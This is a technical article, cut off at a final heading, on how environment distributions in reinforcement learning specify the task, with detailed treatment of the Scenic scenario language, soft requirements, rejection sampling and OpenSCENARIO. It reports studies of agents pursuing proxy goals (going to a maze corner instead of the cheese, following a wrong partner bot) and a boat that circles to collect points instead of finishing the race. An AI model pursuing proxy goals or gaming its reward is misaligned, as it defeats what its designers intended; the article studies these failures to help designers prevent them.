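# Scenario and environment description languages for reinforcement learning: specifying the distribution of training tasks

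## What an environment distribution is and why it specifies the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent usually trains in many situations. A robot arm practises on thousands of simulated bins with differently arranged objects, a driving program on thousands of simulated junctions, and a game-playing program on maps that a generator keeps producing. Each fully specified situation is a *level*, and the *environment distribution* is the probability distribution from which the levels come. Engineers write this distribution in dedicated scenario languages such as Scenic, in text formats for game maps and rules, as ranges of simulator settings, or in ordinary code, and some now have language models write the code.

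Mathematically, the levels are part of the task specification, along with the reward function, rather than just practice material.

### One process, many levels

At each time step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists its parts as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function (the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action) and a distribution over starting states.

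That describes a single level. For a whole family of levels, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, left part of the process open. A developer supplies, say, a navigation task in which the positions of the obstacles are free parameters, and each setting of those parameters yields one complete environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write a simple version of this "underspecified" process as $\langle \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$. $\Theta$ is the set of levels, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are the actions and states, $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ is the distribution of starting states on level $\theta$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the transition function, which may also depend on $\theta$. The reward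 function $R$ comes separately, so that one can compare several goals on the same levels. Let $r_k$ be the reward that $R$ gives for the agent's $k$-th action. On one level, the expected return of a policy is

$$V^R(\pi;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\big]$$

and over an environment distribution $\Lambda$ it is the average

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[V^R(\pi;\theta)\right].$$

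Fixed-distribution training looks for the policy that maximizes this average while $\Lambda$ stays the same. Some papers call this domain randomization, but roboticists use that name more narrowly, for drawing a simulator's physical or visual parameters at random so that a policy transfers to the real world. The designer chooses both $R$ and $\Lambda$, and changing either can change which policy is best.

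Kirk and colleagues use a closely related model, the contextual Markov decision process, in which each episode starts with a randomly drawn "context" that stays fixed until the episode ends. Their running example is Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games from OpenAI in which a number called the seed determines the level. Agents train on 200 seeds and are tested on levels drawn from the full set of seeds.

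The parameters $\theta$ control more of the task in some papers than in others. In the maze of *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), the level sets the positions of the goal and the obstacles, and all levels share the same movement rules and reward function. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) lets $\theta$ set the reward function too, and compares the process without $\theta$ to a level editor, because there is no definite task until someone sets the parameters. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of how researchers classify training environments, counts only the states, actions and transition rules as the "environment" and puts the distribution of starting states under "task" with the reward, so under its classification most of what a maze generator does is specify the task.

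### The cheese in the corner

Suppose a designer wants a mouse in a maze to find a piece of cheese, and correctly writes a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for reaching it. The level generator builds a new maze every time but always puts the cheese in the top-left corner. A different reward function gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches the top-left corner. On a level where the shortest route there takes 12 moves, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, a mouse that takes this route has a return of $0.99^{11} \approx 0.90$ under either function. A mouse that takes 30 moves has a return of $0.99^{29} \approx 0.75$ under either. Both functions give the same return for every route on every training level, so every policy has the same average return over $\Lambda$ under both.

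A learning algorithm receives only observations, actions and rewards. If every training maze has the cheese in the corner, rewarding the agent for reaching the cheese or for reaching the corner produces identical training logs and policies from the same random seed. Ten million more mazes from the same generator would not distinguish the two goals, because they would all have the cheese in the corner. Here, "go to the cheese" is the *intended goal* and "go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behavior on most training levels (in this case, exactly the same on all of them).

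*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this as a lemma. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution, which is a weaker condition than the one the mouse meets. If the second objective requires very different behavior elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that follows the second objective as soon as the situation changes. The lemma shows that this is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. It also shows that a better reward function would not help, because the reward function in the lemma is already the right one. The paper's definition of a "training strategy" therefore includes the sampling procedure as a separate component, alongside the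 objective and the learning algorithm.

When the training levels don't distinguish between two goals, the biases of the network and the learning algorithm determine which one the agent learns, and it is often the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on Procgen's maze game with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within progressively larger regions around the corner. This helped, but the agents still used location as a cue until the region was quite large.

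It is hard to predict which cue an agent will follow. In another of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek colored shapes in small mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than color. Preferences in their setup were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the favored object in about 90% of held-out pairs. But a designer who counts on the network to favor the right cue is relying on details that differ between two fairly similar maze experiments.

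A maze with the cheese somewhere else would supply the missing information. A *distinguishing level* is one on which some behavior that is best for the proxy goal is poor for the intended goal. If the cheese is five moves away in the other direction, a mouse that goes for it gets about 0.96, and a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets nothing. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing, but a maze with the cheese on the only path to the corner is not, because a corner-seeking mouse runs into it on the way. The definition includes the word "some" because a mouse that has reached the corner, and has nothing more to gain there, might happen to wander over to the cheese. The level still counts as distinguishing, because another equally good corner-seeker would have stayed in the corner.

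Because the objective is an average, the weights in $\Lambda$ matter as well as the list of levels. If one maze in 10,000 is distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1, a corner-seeking mouse gives up at most 0.0001 of average return. Real training runs miss the optimum by more than that. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training against regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the policy's own, removes this weakness in theory.)

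### What an agent can ignore, rely on and never weigh up

Besides corners, a set of levels determines which features of the world an agent can ignore, which correlations it can rely on, and which trade-offs it has to make, whether or not anyone intends it.

If it never rains in a driving simulator, a policy can ignore how wet the road is without lowering its return. The person who writes the reward can also overlook rain. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a designer who has clear weather in mind and so forgets to specify that the car should slow down on wet roads.

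Correlations are more treacherous, because relying on them is sensible while they hold. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated negative rewards, even though its observations included those rewards.

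An agent may not learn to make a trade-off if its training episodes end before the trade-off matters. Shah and colleagues built a small grid game in which an agent collects apples (+1 each), avoids monsters (−1 per collision) and can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are useful then. Agents that trained on 25-step episodes and then played for 200 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples as a result. Agents that trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents that trained on 200-step episodes. The short-episode agents did eat some apples in training, and shields never earned them a reward, so they had evidence that the goal was to collect apples rather than shields, but too little pressure to use it. The problem was the episode length, a setting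 that few people would think of as part of the environment distribution.

### Wrong rewards and wrong levels

The sphere game and the grid game show *goal misgeneralization*, in which the training reward is correct and the agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a proxy goal. An unwanted goal can also come from *reward misspecification*, in which the reward function itself rewards something other than the intended goal. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circles on the spot to collect points and never finishes the race. Scoring the bad behavior with the training reward is a practical way to distinguish the two. The circling boat scores well, while the agent that follows the wrong bot and the mouse in its empty corner score terribly. When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was ordinary incompetence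 rather than goal misgeneralization, because the agent had lost its skills, and they note that it is much less harmful than competently following the wrong bot.

This test is hard to apply to levels that the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who trains a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. Once in use, the robot meets lava, which her reward does not penalize, and drives straight into it. Alice's reward was misspecified, but the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava, because adding one would not have changed the robot's behavior on her lava-free training levels. The paper therefore proposes that a robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, given the levels for which the designer wrote it, and plan cautiously where that evidence leaves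 the intended reward uncertain. On this view, interpreting a reward function requires knowing $\Lambda$.

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) makes the same point with the example of a baking robot. If the robot will only ever bake in the kitchen where it was trained, the choice between two rewards that lead to the same behavior there doesn't matter, but it might matter in a different kitchen. Cleanly separating the two failures therefore requires assuming that the reward stays correct on levels that training doesn't usually include. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and concede that real reward functions may fail on those levels.

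Designers can also take advantage of the dependence on levels. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares two ways of helping an agent learn: adding hints to the reward, or keeping the reward sparse and making the training environment more helpful. In sample runs of a hunting task, the agents trained in modified environments finished within 15 steps, while the two agents trained with modified rewards did not finish within 100. A few sample runs are weak evidence, but the failures are consistent with the biases that the reward hints had introduced.

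### Four ways to write the distribution down

Any program that outputs levels defines a $\Lambda$. People use four main kinds of notation, which differ in how much of the task the author can set.

| Notation | Layout | Dynamics | Other agents | Reward | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario program (e.g. Scenic) | Yes | Mostly left to the simulator | Yes, including behavior | Usually in separate training code | Often |
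| Level file (e.g. NetHack des-file) | Yes | Left to the game engine | Placement only | In separate code | In the engine or separate code |
| Level file with a rules file (VGDL) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a score | Yes |
| Parameter ranges | Seldom | Yes | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
| General-purpose code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A scenario program specifies how objects may be positioned relative to one another and how the other road users or robots behave, and each run samples one scene. A level file is a map written as text. In the dungeon game NetHack, level files called des-files can leave the choice of a monster or its position to chance. In a format without such commands, each file describes one fixed level, so the distribution comes only from how someone picks among the files. VGDL, the Video Game Description Language, adds to the map a second text that lists the kinds of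 object, what happens when two collide, and when the game ends.

An engineer using parameter ranges sets, for example, a minimum and maximum friction coefficient, and the simulator draws a value from that range for each episode. Kirk and colleagues observe that when a policy moves from simulation to reality, the context generally affects the dynamics, observations and states, but probably not the reward.

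General-purpose code can set everything, but with some loss of control. For each of their environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote two generators, one that produces mostly distinguishing levels and one that produces mostly non-distinguishing levels, and mixed them in any proportion they wanted. They could do this because they knew the proxy goal beforehand. In Procgen, the experimenter selects levels by seed and can't tell from a seed where the cheese will be. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks that consist entirely of generated levels, and recommend combining generation with factors that the experimenter can vary directly.

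The simulator or the surrounding code sets the value of anything that a notation cannot express. In terms of $\Lambda$, that is a distribution with all its probability on one point. The episode length in the grid game was fixed this way, as was the coin's position at the right-hand end of the CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training. A reviewer may notice a fixed position in a short scenario program, where it has its own line, but in a generator of several thousand lines it can be a side effect of how the code carves corridors. Dennis and colleagues doubted that developers could enumerate the relevant edge cases of the real world, and noted that even a developer who knew them all would need much time to write the distribution.

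## Writing a driving or robot scenario as a probabilistic program

Scenario languages such as Scenic save some of that writing time because a sampler fills in the coordinates. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) introduced the language for still scenes. In a longer paper with the same title, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added agents that move and react. They point out that placing a dozen cars uniformly at random would leave many of them facing sideways or overlapping. About 20 lines of Scenic produce plausible bumper-to-bumper traffic.

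Scenic is a probabilistic programming language. An expression such as `Range(10, 20)` stands for a random draw, so a program defines a probability distribution over outputs. The distribution can be as narrow as one car at exact coordinates or as broad as "a car on the road".

### Parking a car badly

A minimal program has three lines, given here in the current syntax:

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model
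ego = new Car
new Car
```

The first line loads a world model, a library that defines cars, lanes and curbs for several driving simulators. The language itself contains only general geometry. The second line creates the *ego*, the reference object of the scene, which in training is normally the car that the learning agent drives. The third line creates another car.

Neither car has a stated position, so the defaults of the class `Car` place each one at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there. These defaults already make some environments more likely than others. Because the point is uniform over the road surface, a stretch of four-lane road gets about four times as many cars as an equally long stretch of one-lane road. In the library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the 13 car models are equally likely, while the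 colors follow real-world statistics.

For a badly parked car, the author replaces the last line with these:

```
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

Here `spot` is a random point on the part of the curb visible from the ego, with a direction along the road. `tilt` is an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to either side with equal probability. The car stands half a meter from the curb, turned away from the traffic direction by `tilt`. Without `relative to roadDirection`, the angle would be measured from north.

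Phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5` are *specifiers*. An author can write them in any order, although they depend on one another. Here, 0.5 is the distance in meters from the curb to the side of the car, not its center, so the car's position depends on its width, which depends on its model. In an ordinary language, the author would have to draw the model first, compute the position from its width, and pass both to the function that creates the car. Scenic treats each specifier as a function that takes some properties of the object and returns others. It fills in defaults for whatever the author left out, builds a dependency graph of the properties, and evaluates the specifiers in an order that satisfies those dependencies. In this program, the order is model, width, position, heading.

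Two specifiers that both set a position cause an error, but a specifier can override a value that another supplies as optional. For example, `left of spot` also supplies an optional heading (that of the curb), which `facing` overrides. Circular dependencies cause errors too. If `spot` were only a pair of coordinates, `left of` would need the car's heading to determine which way left is. But `facing tilt relative to roadDirection` needs the car's position to look up the traffic direction, so neither specifier could be evaluated first.

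Variables can introduce correlations by accident, because a variable holds one draw per scene. If three parked cars all use `tilt`, they all stand at the same angle, and an agent that sees the first car can predict the other two. An author who wants independent angles has to write a separate draw for each car. (Scenic has a function, `resample`, that does this for the basic distributions.)

### Requirements and noise

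Scenic automatically checks that the parked car doesn't overlap the ego, although no line in the program above requires this. In the version that Fremont and colleagues describe, every object must lie inside the workspace, must not intersect another object, and must be visible from the ego. These checks shape the environment distribution as much as the written lines do. Unless the user switches off the visibility check, the agent never trains on an episode that starts with another car out of view.

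Programmers add their own conditions with `require`. A tutorial for CARLA, a driving simulator, uses the hard requirement `require (distance to intersection) > 80` to keep the scene more than 80 meters from an intersection. A soft requirement such as `require[0.9]` should make its condition hold in at least 90% of scenes. Fremont and colleagues suggest using soft requirements to guarantee that a training set has enough examples of some condition.

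The line `mutate parked` adds Gaussian noise to the car's position and heading, with default standard deviations of 1 meter and 5 degrees, and `mutate parked by 2` doubles both standard deviations. This is useful for generating variations on a real scene that someone has copied into a program. Scenic adds the noise before it checks the requirements, so it rejects any scene where one car ends up inside another. Because of these checks, the noise in the accepted scenes is lopsided near a curb or a wall.

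The same constructs work for robots. Fremont and colleagues wrote a program for a Mars rover that can climb over rocks. The program puts the goal at a random place on the far side of the workspace and picks a bottleneck roughly on the way there (a `require` line keeps the directions to the goal and the bottleneck within 10 degrees of each other). It places a big rock in the bottleneck and a pipe that the rover cannot climb on each side, with a gap between the pipes of 1.2 times the rover's width. It then adds more rocks and pipes at random. A route planner has to consider climbing on these levels, whereas randomly scattered rubble might seldom force it to.

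### Making the other road users move

A *behavior* is a function that runs alongside the simulation and issues actions for one agent. This one makes the parked car pull out when the ego comes near:

```
behavior PullOut(trigger):
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

Adding `with behavior PullOut(Range(10, 20))` to the parked car gives it the `PullOut` behavior. At each time step, every behavior either specifies actions or waits. Scenic passes the actions to the simulator, which advances one step, and Scenic then reads back the new positions and speeds.

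The position of a random draw within a behavior determines how long the drawn value lasts. If the author draws a car's braking strength before the loop, it stays the same for the whole episode, and the agent can infer from the first braking how hard the car will brake later. If the draw is inside the loop, the strength changes at every step, so the agent cannot predict later braking from earlier braking.

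Interrupts let a scenario's author extend an existing behavior without rewriting it. The author puts lane following in a `try` block and adds a clause like `interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Object) < 5` with an instruction to brake. When an object comes within five meters, Scenic suspends lane following, brakes the car, and later resumes lane following where it left off. If several clauses apply, later ones take precedence over earlier ones, and those in an outer `try` block over those in an inner one. An author can therefore wrap a finished driver, which has its own rules for overtaking and avoiding collisions, in a new behavior that makes it brake suddenly in one chosen area.

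A behavior can also have preconditions and invariants. For example, lane following assumes that the car is on the road. If the car has swerved onto the shoulder to avoid an accident, that assumption fails, and Scenic discards the simulation unless the program specifies how to recover.

Other statements constrain the episode as a whole. `require always` means a condition must hold at every step, and `require eventually` means it must hold at some step. For conditions that depend on earlier steps, such as "cars A and B enter the intersection before car C", the programmer writes a *monitor*, which runs at every step like a behavior but controls no agent.

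By default a scenario runs forever, so the author sets a time limit or a `terminate when` condition. The CARLA tutorial ends its scenario once the ego slows below 0.1 meters per second within 30 meters of the obstacle. That's sensible for a demonstration, but an agent trained on it would never have to decide how to start moving again. The short episodes in Shah and colleagues' grid game caused a similar problem.

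Finally, an author can package all this as a named `scenario` with parameters, run several scenarios in parallel or in sequence, and pick among them at random with `do choose`. The weights in `do choose` may differ from the scenarios' shares of episodes, because Scenic chooses only among scenarios whose preconditions hold. Suppose a car running a red light has weight 2, a jaywalker weight 1 and a parked car weight 1. If all three are always possible, the parked car gets a quarter of the episodes. If it needs a road shoulder and half of the roads have none, it gets an eighth, and the red-light runner's share rises from 50% to about 58%.

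### What the program means

Fremont and colleagues define a program's output as a scene and a policy for the agents that the program controls. The scene gives a value for every property of every object and for global settings such as the weather. The policy is a function, possibly random, from the history of scenes to those agents' next actions. The program does not include the learner's own policy, $\pi$. It also does not include the trajectories, because the physics is in the simulator. A level is one output of the program, together with the simulator's physics.

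The distribution over these pairs comes about in two stages. Running the program without any of its requirements gives a distribution $P_0$. Scenic then discards every run that violates a requirement and rescales the rest:

$$\Lambda(\theta) = \frac{P_0(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\theta \text{ meets every requirement}]}{P_0(\text{every requirement holds})}$$

(One exception is that an author can hand some parameters to an external sampler such as VerifAI, which may change their distribution as it searches for failures.)

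Statisticians call this conditioning, and it changes quantities that the requirement doesn't seem to touch. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and require $x + y > 1$. Half of the unit square satisfies this, so Scenic rejects half of the samples. A given $x$ survives if $y$ is above $1 - x$, which has probability $x$, so small values of $x$ rarely survive. The accepted values of $x$ have density $2x$, and their mean is

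$$\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x \, dx = \frac{2}{3},$$

up from $1/2$. The same happens to $y$. The two are also no longer independent, because a low $x$ survives only with a high $y$, and their correlation is now $-1/2$. If $x$ stood for the gap to the next car and $y$ for that car's speed, the agent would train in traffic where nearby cars tend to be fast, although no line of the program mentions such a link.

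The badly parked car has a similar problem. A car 4.5 meters long and 1.9 meters wide has its center 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45 meters from the curb. When the car is turned by an angle $\alpha$, the corner nearest the curb is $0.95\cos\alpha + 2.25\sin\alpha$ meters from the center, measured across the road. Beyond about 13.5 degrees, this distance is more than 1.45 meters and the corner sticks out over the curb. If the road region ends at a straight curb and the whole car has to stay on the road, Scenic rejects the scene. The program specifies angles of 10 to 20 degrees, but this car only appears at angles of 10 to about 13.5. Shorter cars can turn further without being rejected, so the accepted scenes contain more of them than the equal weights suggest.

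Requirements on the whole episode cause a different problem, because the agent can affect whether they hold. Suppose an author wants no crashes in the generated data and writes `require always (distance from ego to parked) > 4`. Scenic discards every simulation in which the ego comes within four meters of `parked` and samples a new one. If the training code also discards these episodes, the agent is never penalized for a near miss. The environment distribution then also depends on the agent's policy, so training no longer maximizes an average over a fixed $\Lambda$. It is safer to put conditions on the ego's behavior in the reward function or in a test.

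### A soft requirement with two meanings

Under `require[0.5]`, Scenic in effect tosses a fair coin and enforces the condition only if the coin lands heads. If the condition holds in 10% of scenes beforehand, how often it holds in accepted scenes depends on whether Scenic tosses the coin again after a rejection.

Suppose that Scenic tosses the coin once and keeps the result until it finds an acceptable scene. In half of the cases it enforces the condition, which then always holds. In the other half the condition holds 10% of the time, as before. The total is

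$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55.$$

Now suppose that Scenic tosses the coin again on each attempt. An attempt survives if the condition holds (probability 0.1, whatever the coin shows), or if the condition fails and the coin comes up tails (probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45). The condition therefore holds in

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.45} \approx 0.18$$

of the accepted scenes. Heads usually leads to a rejection, and the next toss then has another chance of coming up tails.

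The formal semantics in the appendix of Fremont and colleagues' paper flips a coin in each run to decide whether to enforce the requirement, discards the runs that violate an enforced requirement, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Taken literally, this makes the condition hold in 18% of scenes. But the paper states that under `require[p]` the condition clearly holds with probability at least $p$. If the condition has probability $q$ before the requirement is applied, the literal semantics raises it to $q/(1 - p(1-q))$, which reaches $p$ only if $q$ is at least $p/(1+p)$. For $p = 0.5$, the condition would have to hold in at least a third of scenes before the requirement is applied.

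The documentation follows the other reading. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation* page, the tool first decides which requirements to enforce for this sample and then draws the random values. After a rejection it goes back to the drawing step and leaves the earlier decision alone. The probability is then $p + (1-p)q$, which is never below $p$, so Scenic's *Statements Reference* is right to promise "at least". The source code fits this too. In the requirement classes of Scenic, each requirement stores its probability, but the check itself involves no random draw, so the coin toss has to come from somewhere else in the program. Users should therefore expect 55%. (An author who wants exactly 50% would write `require[0.444]`.)

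The guarantee can still fail for very rare conditions. By default, Scenic stops looking for a scene after 2,000 attempts. If the condition holds in one scene in 5,000, a search that enforces it succeeds within the limit only about a third of the time. If the training script responds to each failure by requesting another scene, Scenic tosses the coin again, and the condition ends up in about 25% of scenes instead of 50%. This could easily happen to someone who uses a soft requirement to raise the share of rare distinguishing levels.

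### Rejection sampling and its shortcuts

All of this relies on *rejection sampling*, which draws a complete scene, checks the requirements, and starts over if any of them fails. It works for any condition that a program can check, and it produces exactly the distribution that the semantics defines. If the requirements hold with probability $a$, an acceptable scene takes $1/a$ attempts on average. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed several hundred attempts at most, which took a few seconds. At $a = 1/1000$, the limit of 2,000 attempts leaves about a 13.5% chance of getting no scene. Without a limit, the search would never end if the requirements contradicted each other.

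To waste fewer attempts, Scenic *prunes* the space before it starts sampling, which means that it removes positions that cannot lead to an acceptable scene. There are four methods:

- Containment: the center of a car must be some distance from the edge of the road, or part of the car would stick out. Scenic shrinks the allowed region by the smallest distance between the car's center and its outline. For a car 1.9 meters wide on a road 7 meters wide, this removes about 27% of the surface.
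- Orientation: some programs fix the angle between two cars, for instance that they face each other, and cap the distance between them at $M$. Scenic divides the road into pieces with a constant traffic direction and keeps only the parts within $M$ of a piece whose direction fits.
- Size: a row of cars side by side may be too wide for a narrow piece of road. At least one of the cars must then be on another piece, so Scenic keeps only those parts of the narrow piece that lie within $M$ of another.
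- Reachability: a car that has to enter a region within time $T$, with top speed $S$, must start within the distance $S \times T$. At 15 meters per second and 4 seconds, every starting point more than 60 meters from the junction drops out.

Pruning leaves the distribution unchanged, since Scenic would have rejected the removed scenes anyway. It requires the geometric relations to be known before the program runs, which is one reason `if` and `for` may not depend on random values outside behaviors. Fremont and colleagues found that pruning could cut the number of samples by a factor of three or more. That reduction helps when a requirement holds once in 500 attempts, but makes little difference when it holds once in a million.

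Requirements on the whole episode take more computation to enforce, because a violation may only appear after the simulator has run for some time. The physics is a black box to Scenic, which also makes it harder to use the standard techniques of other probabilistic languages. Fremont and colleagues suggest trying one family of these in future work, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which typically moves from one acceptable sample to another by small random changes.

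### What version 3 added

The 2020 version of Scenic modeled scenes in two dimensions, giving each object a rectangular outline and a single heading angle. In version 3, objects are solids such as boxes, spheroids and cones, with a height and three rotation angles. The change matters more for drones, robot arms and hilly terrain than for most roads.

The newer visibility check also accounts for objects that block the view. The flat version counted an object as visible if it was within a certain distance and angle of view, even with a truck in between. An author can now specify a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

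Requirements can now be formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time that uses words such as `always`, `eventually` and `implies`. Parentheses can change the meaning of a formula. If A is "the light is red" and B is "car C is standing still", then `require always A implies B` keeps car C still whenever the light is red. `require (always A) implies B` has an effect only if the light stays red for the entire episode, and even then it applies only to the car's first step. Monitors can now take arguments, so one monitor can check the same condition for several cars.

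Older programs are easy to misread because the meaning of `(10, 20)` has changed. In the 2019 syntax it is a random number between 10 and 20, but in the later syntax it is a pair of coordinates, and the random number is written `Range(10, 20)`.

### OpenSCENARIO and constraint solvers

Carmakers and simulator vendors often exchange scenarios in formats from ASAM, an automotive standards organization. One of these, OpenSCENARIO 1.x, is an XML format. A file lists the vehicles, their starting positions and a storyboard of events, each with an action (change lanes, slow to 20 km/h) and a trigger (the ego vehicle is within 30 meters). The values are fixed numbers or named parameters, so a file with one set of parameter values describes roughly one level. Ranges or probabilities for the parameters go in a separate file.

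Its successor, OpenSCENARIO 2, is a programming language that grew out of M-SDL, a scenario language from the company Foretellix. The user writes constraints, such as a car overtaking on the left at 50 to 80 km/h, and a tool finds concrete values that satisfy them. Fremont and colleagues compared Scenic with M-SDL and found that both have declarative constraints and ways to combine scenarios. The main differences they list are that M-SDL is specific to driving, describes geometry at a lower level, and makes probability distributions optional. They designed Scenic, which may bias their view of which language is more convenient, but whether distributions are optional is a matter of fact.

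| Language | What the author states | What the tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic | Distributions, spatial relations, requirements, behaviors | Physics and rendering |
| OpenSCENARIO 1.x | Vehicles, events, triggers and parameter names | Physics, motion between events, and how to vary any parameter without a stated distribution |
| OpenSCENARIO 2 | Constraints and the order of events | Physics, concrete values and, unless the author specifies them, their probabilities |

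A tool for a constraint-based language can use rejection sampling or a constraint solver, which works out from the constraints which values are still possible. Hardware engineers use solvers to generate random test inputs for chips. If a solver can handle the constraints, it can find a scene that random draws would hit once in a million attempts. Solvers can often handle constraints on ordinary geometry, but usually not on the outcome of a physics simulation.

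But a set of constraints doesn't determine a distribution. For $x + y > 1$, a solver might draw $x$ uniformly from $[0,1]$, because almost any $x$ works with some $y$, and then draw $y$ uniformly between $1 - x$ and 1. Every result satisfies the constraint, but the mean of $x$ is $1/2$ and the mean of $y$ is $3/4$, whereas rejection sampling gives $2/3$ for both. If the solver starts with $y$, the two means swap. A solver that returned $x = y = 1$ every time would also satisfy the constraint.

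A tester who needs one example of a late-braking car can use any of these solutions. In reinforcement learning, however, the probability of each solution is part of the task, and here the solver sets it. Two tools that follow the standard could turn the same file into training runs with very different shares of distinguishing levels, and the difference would not be visible in the file or the reward function.

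## Using scenario programs to train, test and debug

An engineer can set the probabilities in a Scenic program, and so can write a different program for each of the three jobs that Fremont and colleagues describe. To test a system, the engineer writes one narrow program per condition, such as rain at midnight, and compares the system's scores. To train it on a rare case, the engineer writes a program for that case and mixes its output into the ordinary training data. To debug a failure, the engineer writes the failing scene as a program and then varies one feature at a time.

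Between 2018 and 2020, researchers used scenario programs to train, test and debug SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in road images. SqueezeDet learns from labeled images, not rewards, which limits how far the results apply to reinforcement learning. Its precision is the share of its boxes that match a real car, and its recall is the share of real cars that it finds.

The researchers trained the network on 4,000 images from general programs, which placed one to four cars on the roads of *Grand Theft Auto V*. Precision was 83.1% on new images from the same programs, 85.7% at noon in sunshine, and 72.8% at midnight in rain. Recall stayed between 92% and 95%, so the network still found the cars on rainy nights but drew more wrong boxes. The default weather settings made rain less common than sunshine, and they suspect that the training set had too few rainy nights.

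### Overlapping cars in a training set of constant size

Cars are hard to detect when one partly hides another. As a baseline, Fremont and colleagues took 5,000 images from *Driving in the Matrix*, a dataset that another team collected by letting the game's own AI drive at random and taking screenshots. They wrote a short program that places one car 4 to 10 meters behind another, as seen from the camera, and shifts it sideways so that part of it shows. They then replaced a random 250 of the 5,000 images with images from this program. The total stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the change in the mix of images. The figures are percentages, averaged over eight training runs.

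| Training images | Precision, ordinary test | Recall, ordinary test | Precision, overlap test | Recall, overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 5% overlapping cars | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by about six points, and the ordinary scores hardly changed. The gain in recall is smaller than the spread between runs, so it may be noise. Average precision, a separate metric that the baseline dataset's creators had used, gives a clearer result. It rose from 61.7 to 65.8 on overlapping cars, with spreads of 2.2 and 1.2.

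In the 2019 version of the paper, Fremont and colleagues also varied the share of training images with overlapping cars, this time using a general two-car program as the baseline. Recall on overlapping cars was 82.1% with none of these images, 86.9% with a 10% share, 89.7% with 20% and 90.1% with 30%. A 20% share gave most of the improvement, and the ordinary scores did not get worse.

The researchers had reconstructed the game's road map from a bird's-eye picture, and errors in the map put some cars on sidewalks and medians. They removed the affected images by hand, which in effect added a requirement that is not in the code.

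Over-representing rare cases in training is riskier for an agent than for a detector, unless the agent can observe which kind of case it is in. The correct boxes for an image don't depend on how often it appears in training, but when a truck blocks a driving agent's view, the best action depends on what is likely to be behind it, and so on the training frequencies. Suppose the agent loses 1 point by slowing down at a green light and 100 points by colliding with a hidden red-light runner, and slowing down always prevents the collision. Slowing down is then worthwhile if a runner appears in more than 1% of episodes. If the real rate is 0.1% and the training program raises it to 5%, a perfectly trained agent will slow down at every green light where its view is blocked this way, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

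### From one misread image to a new training set

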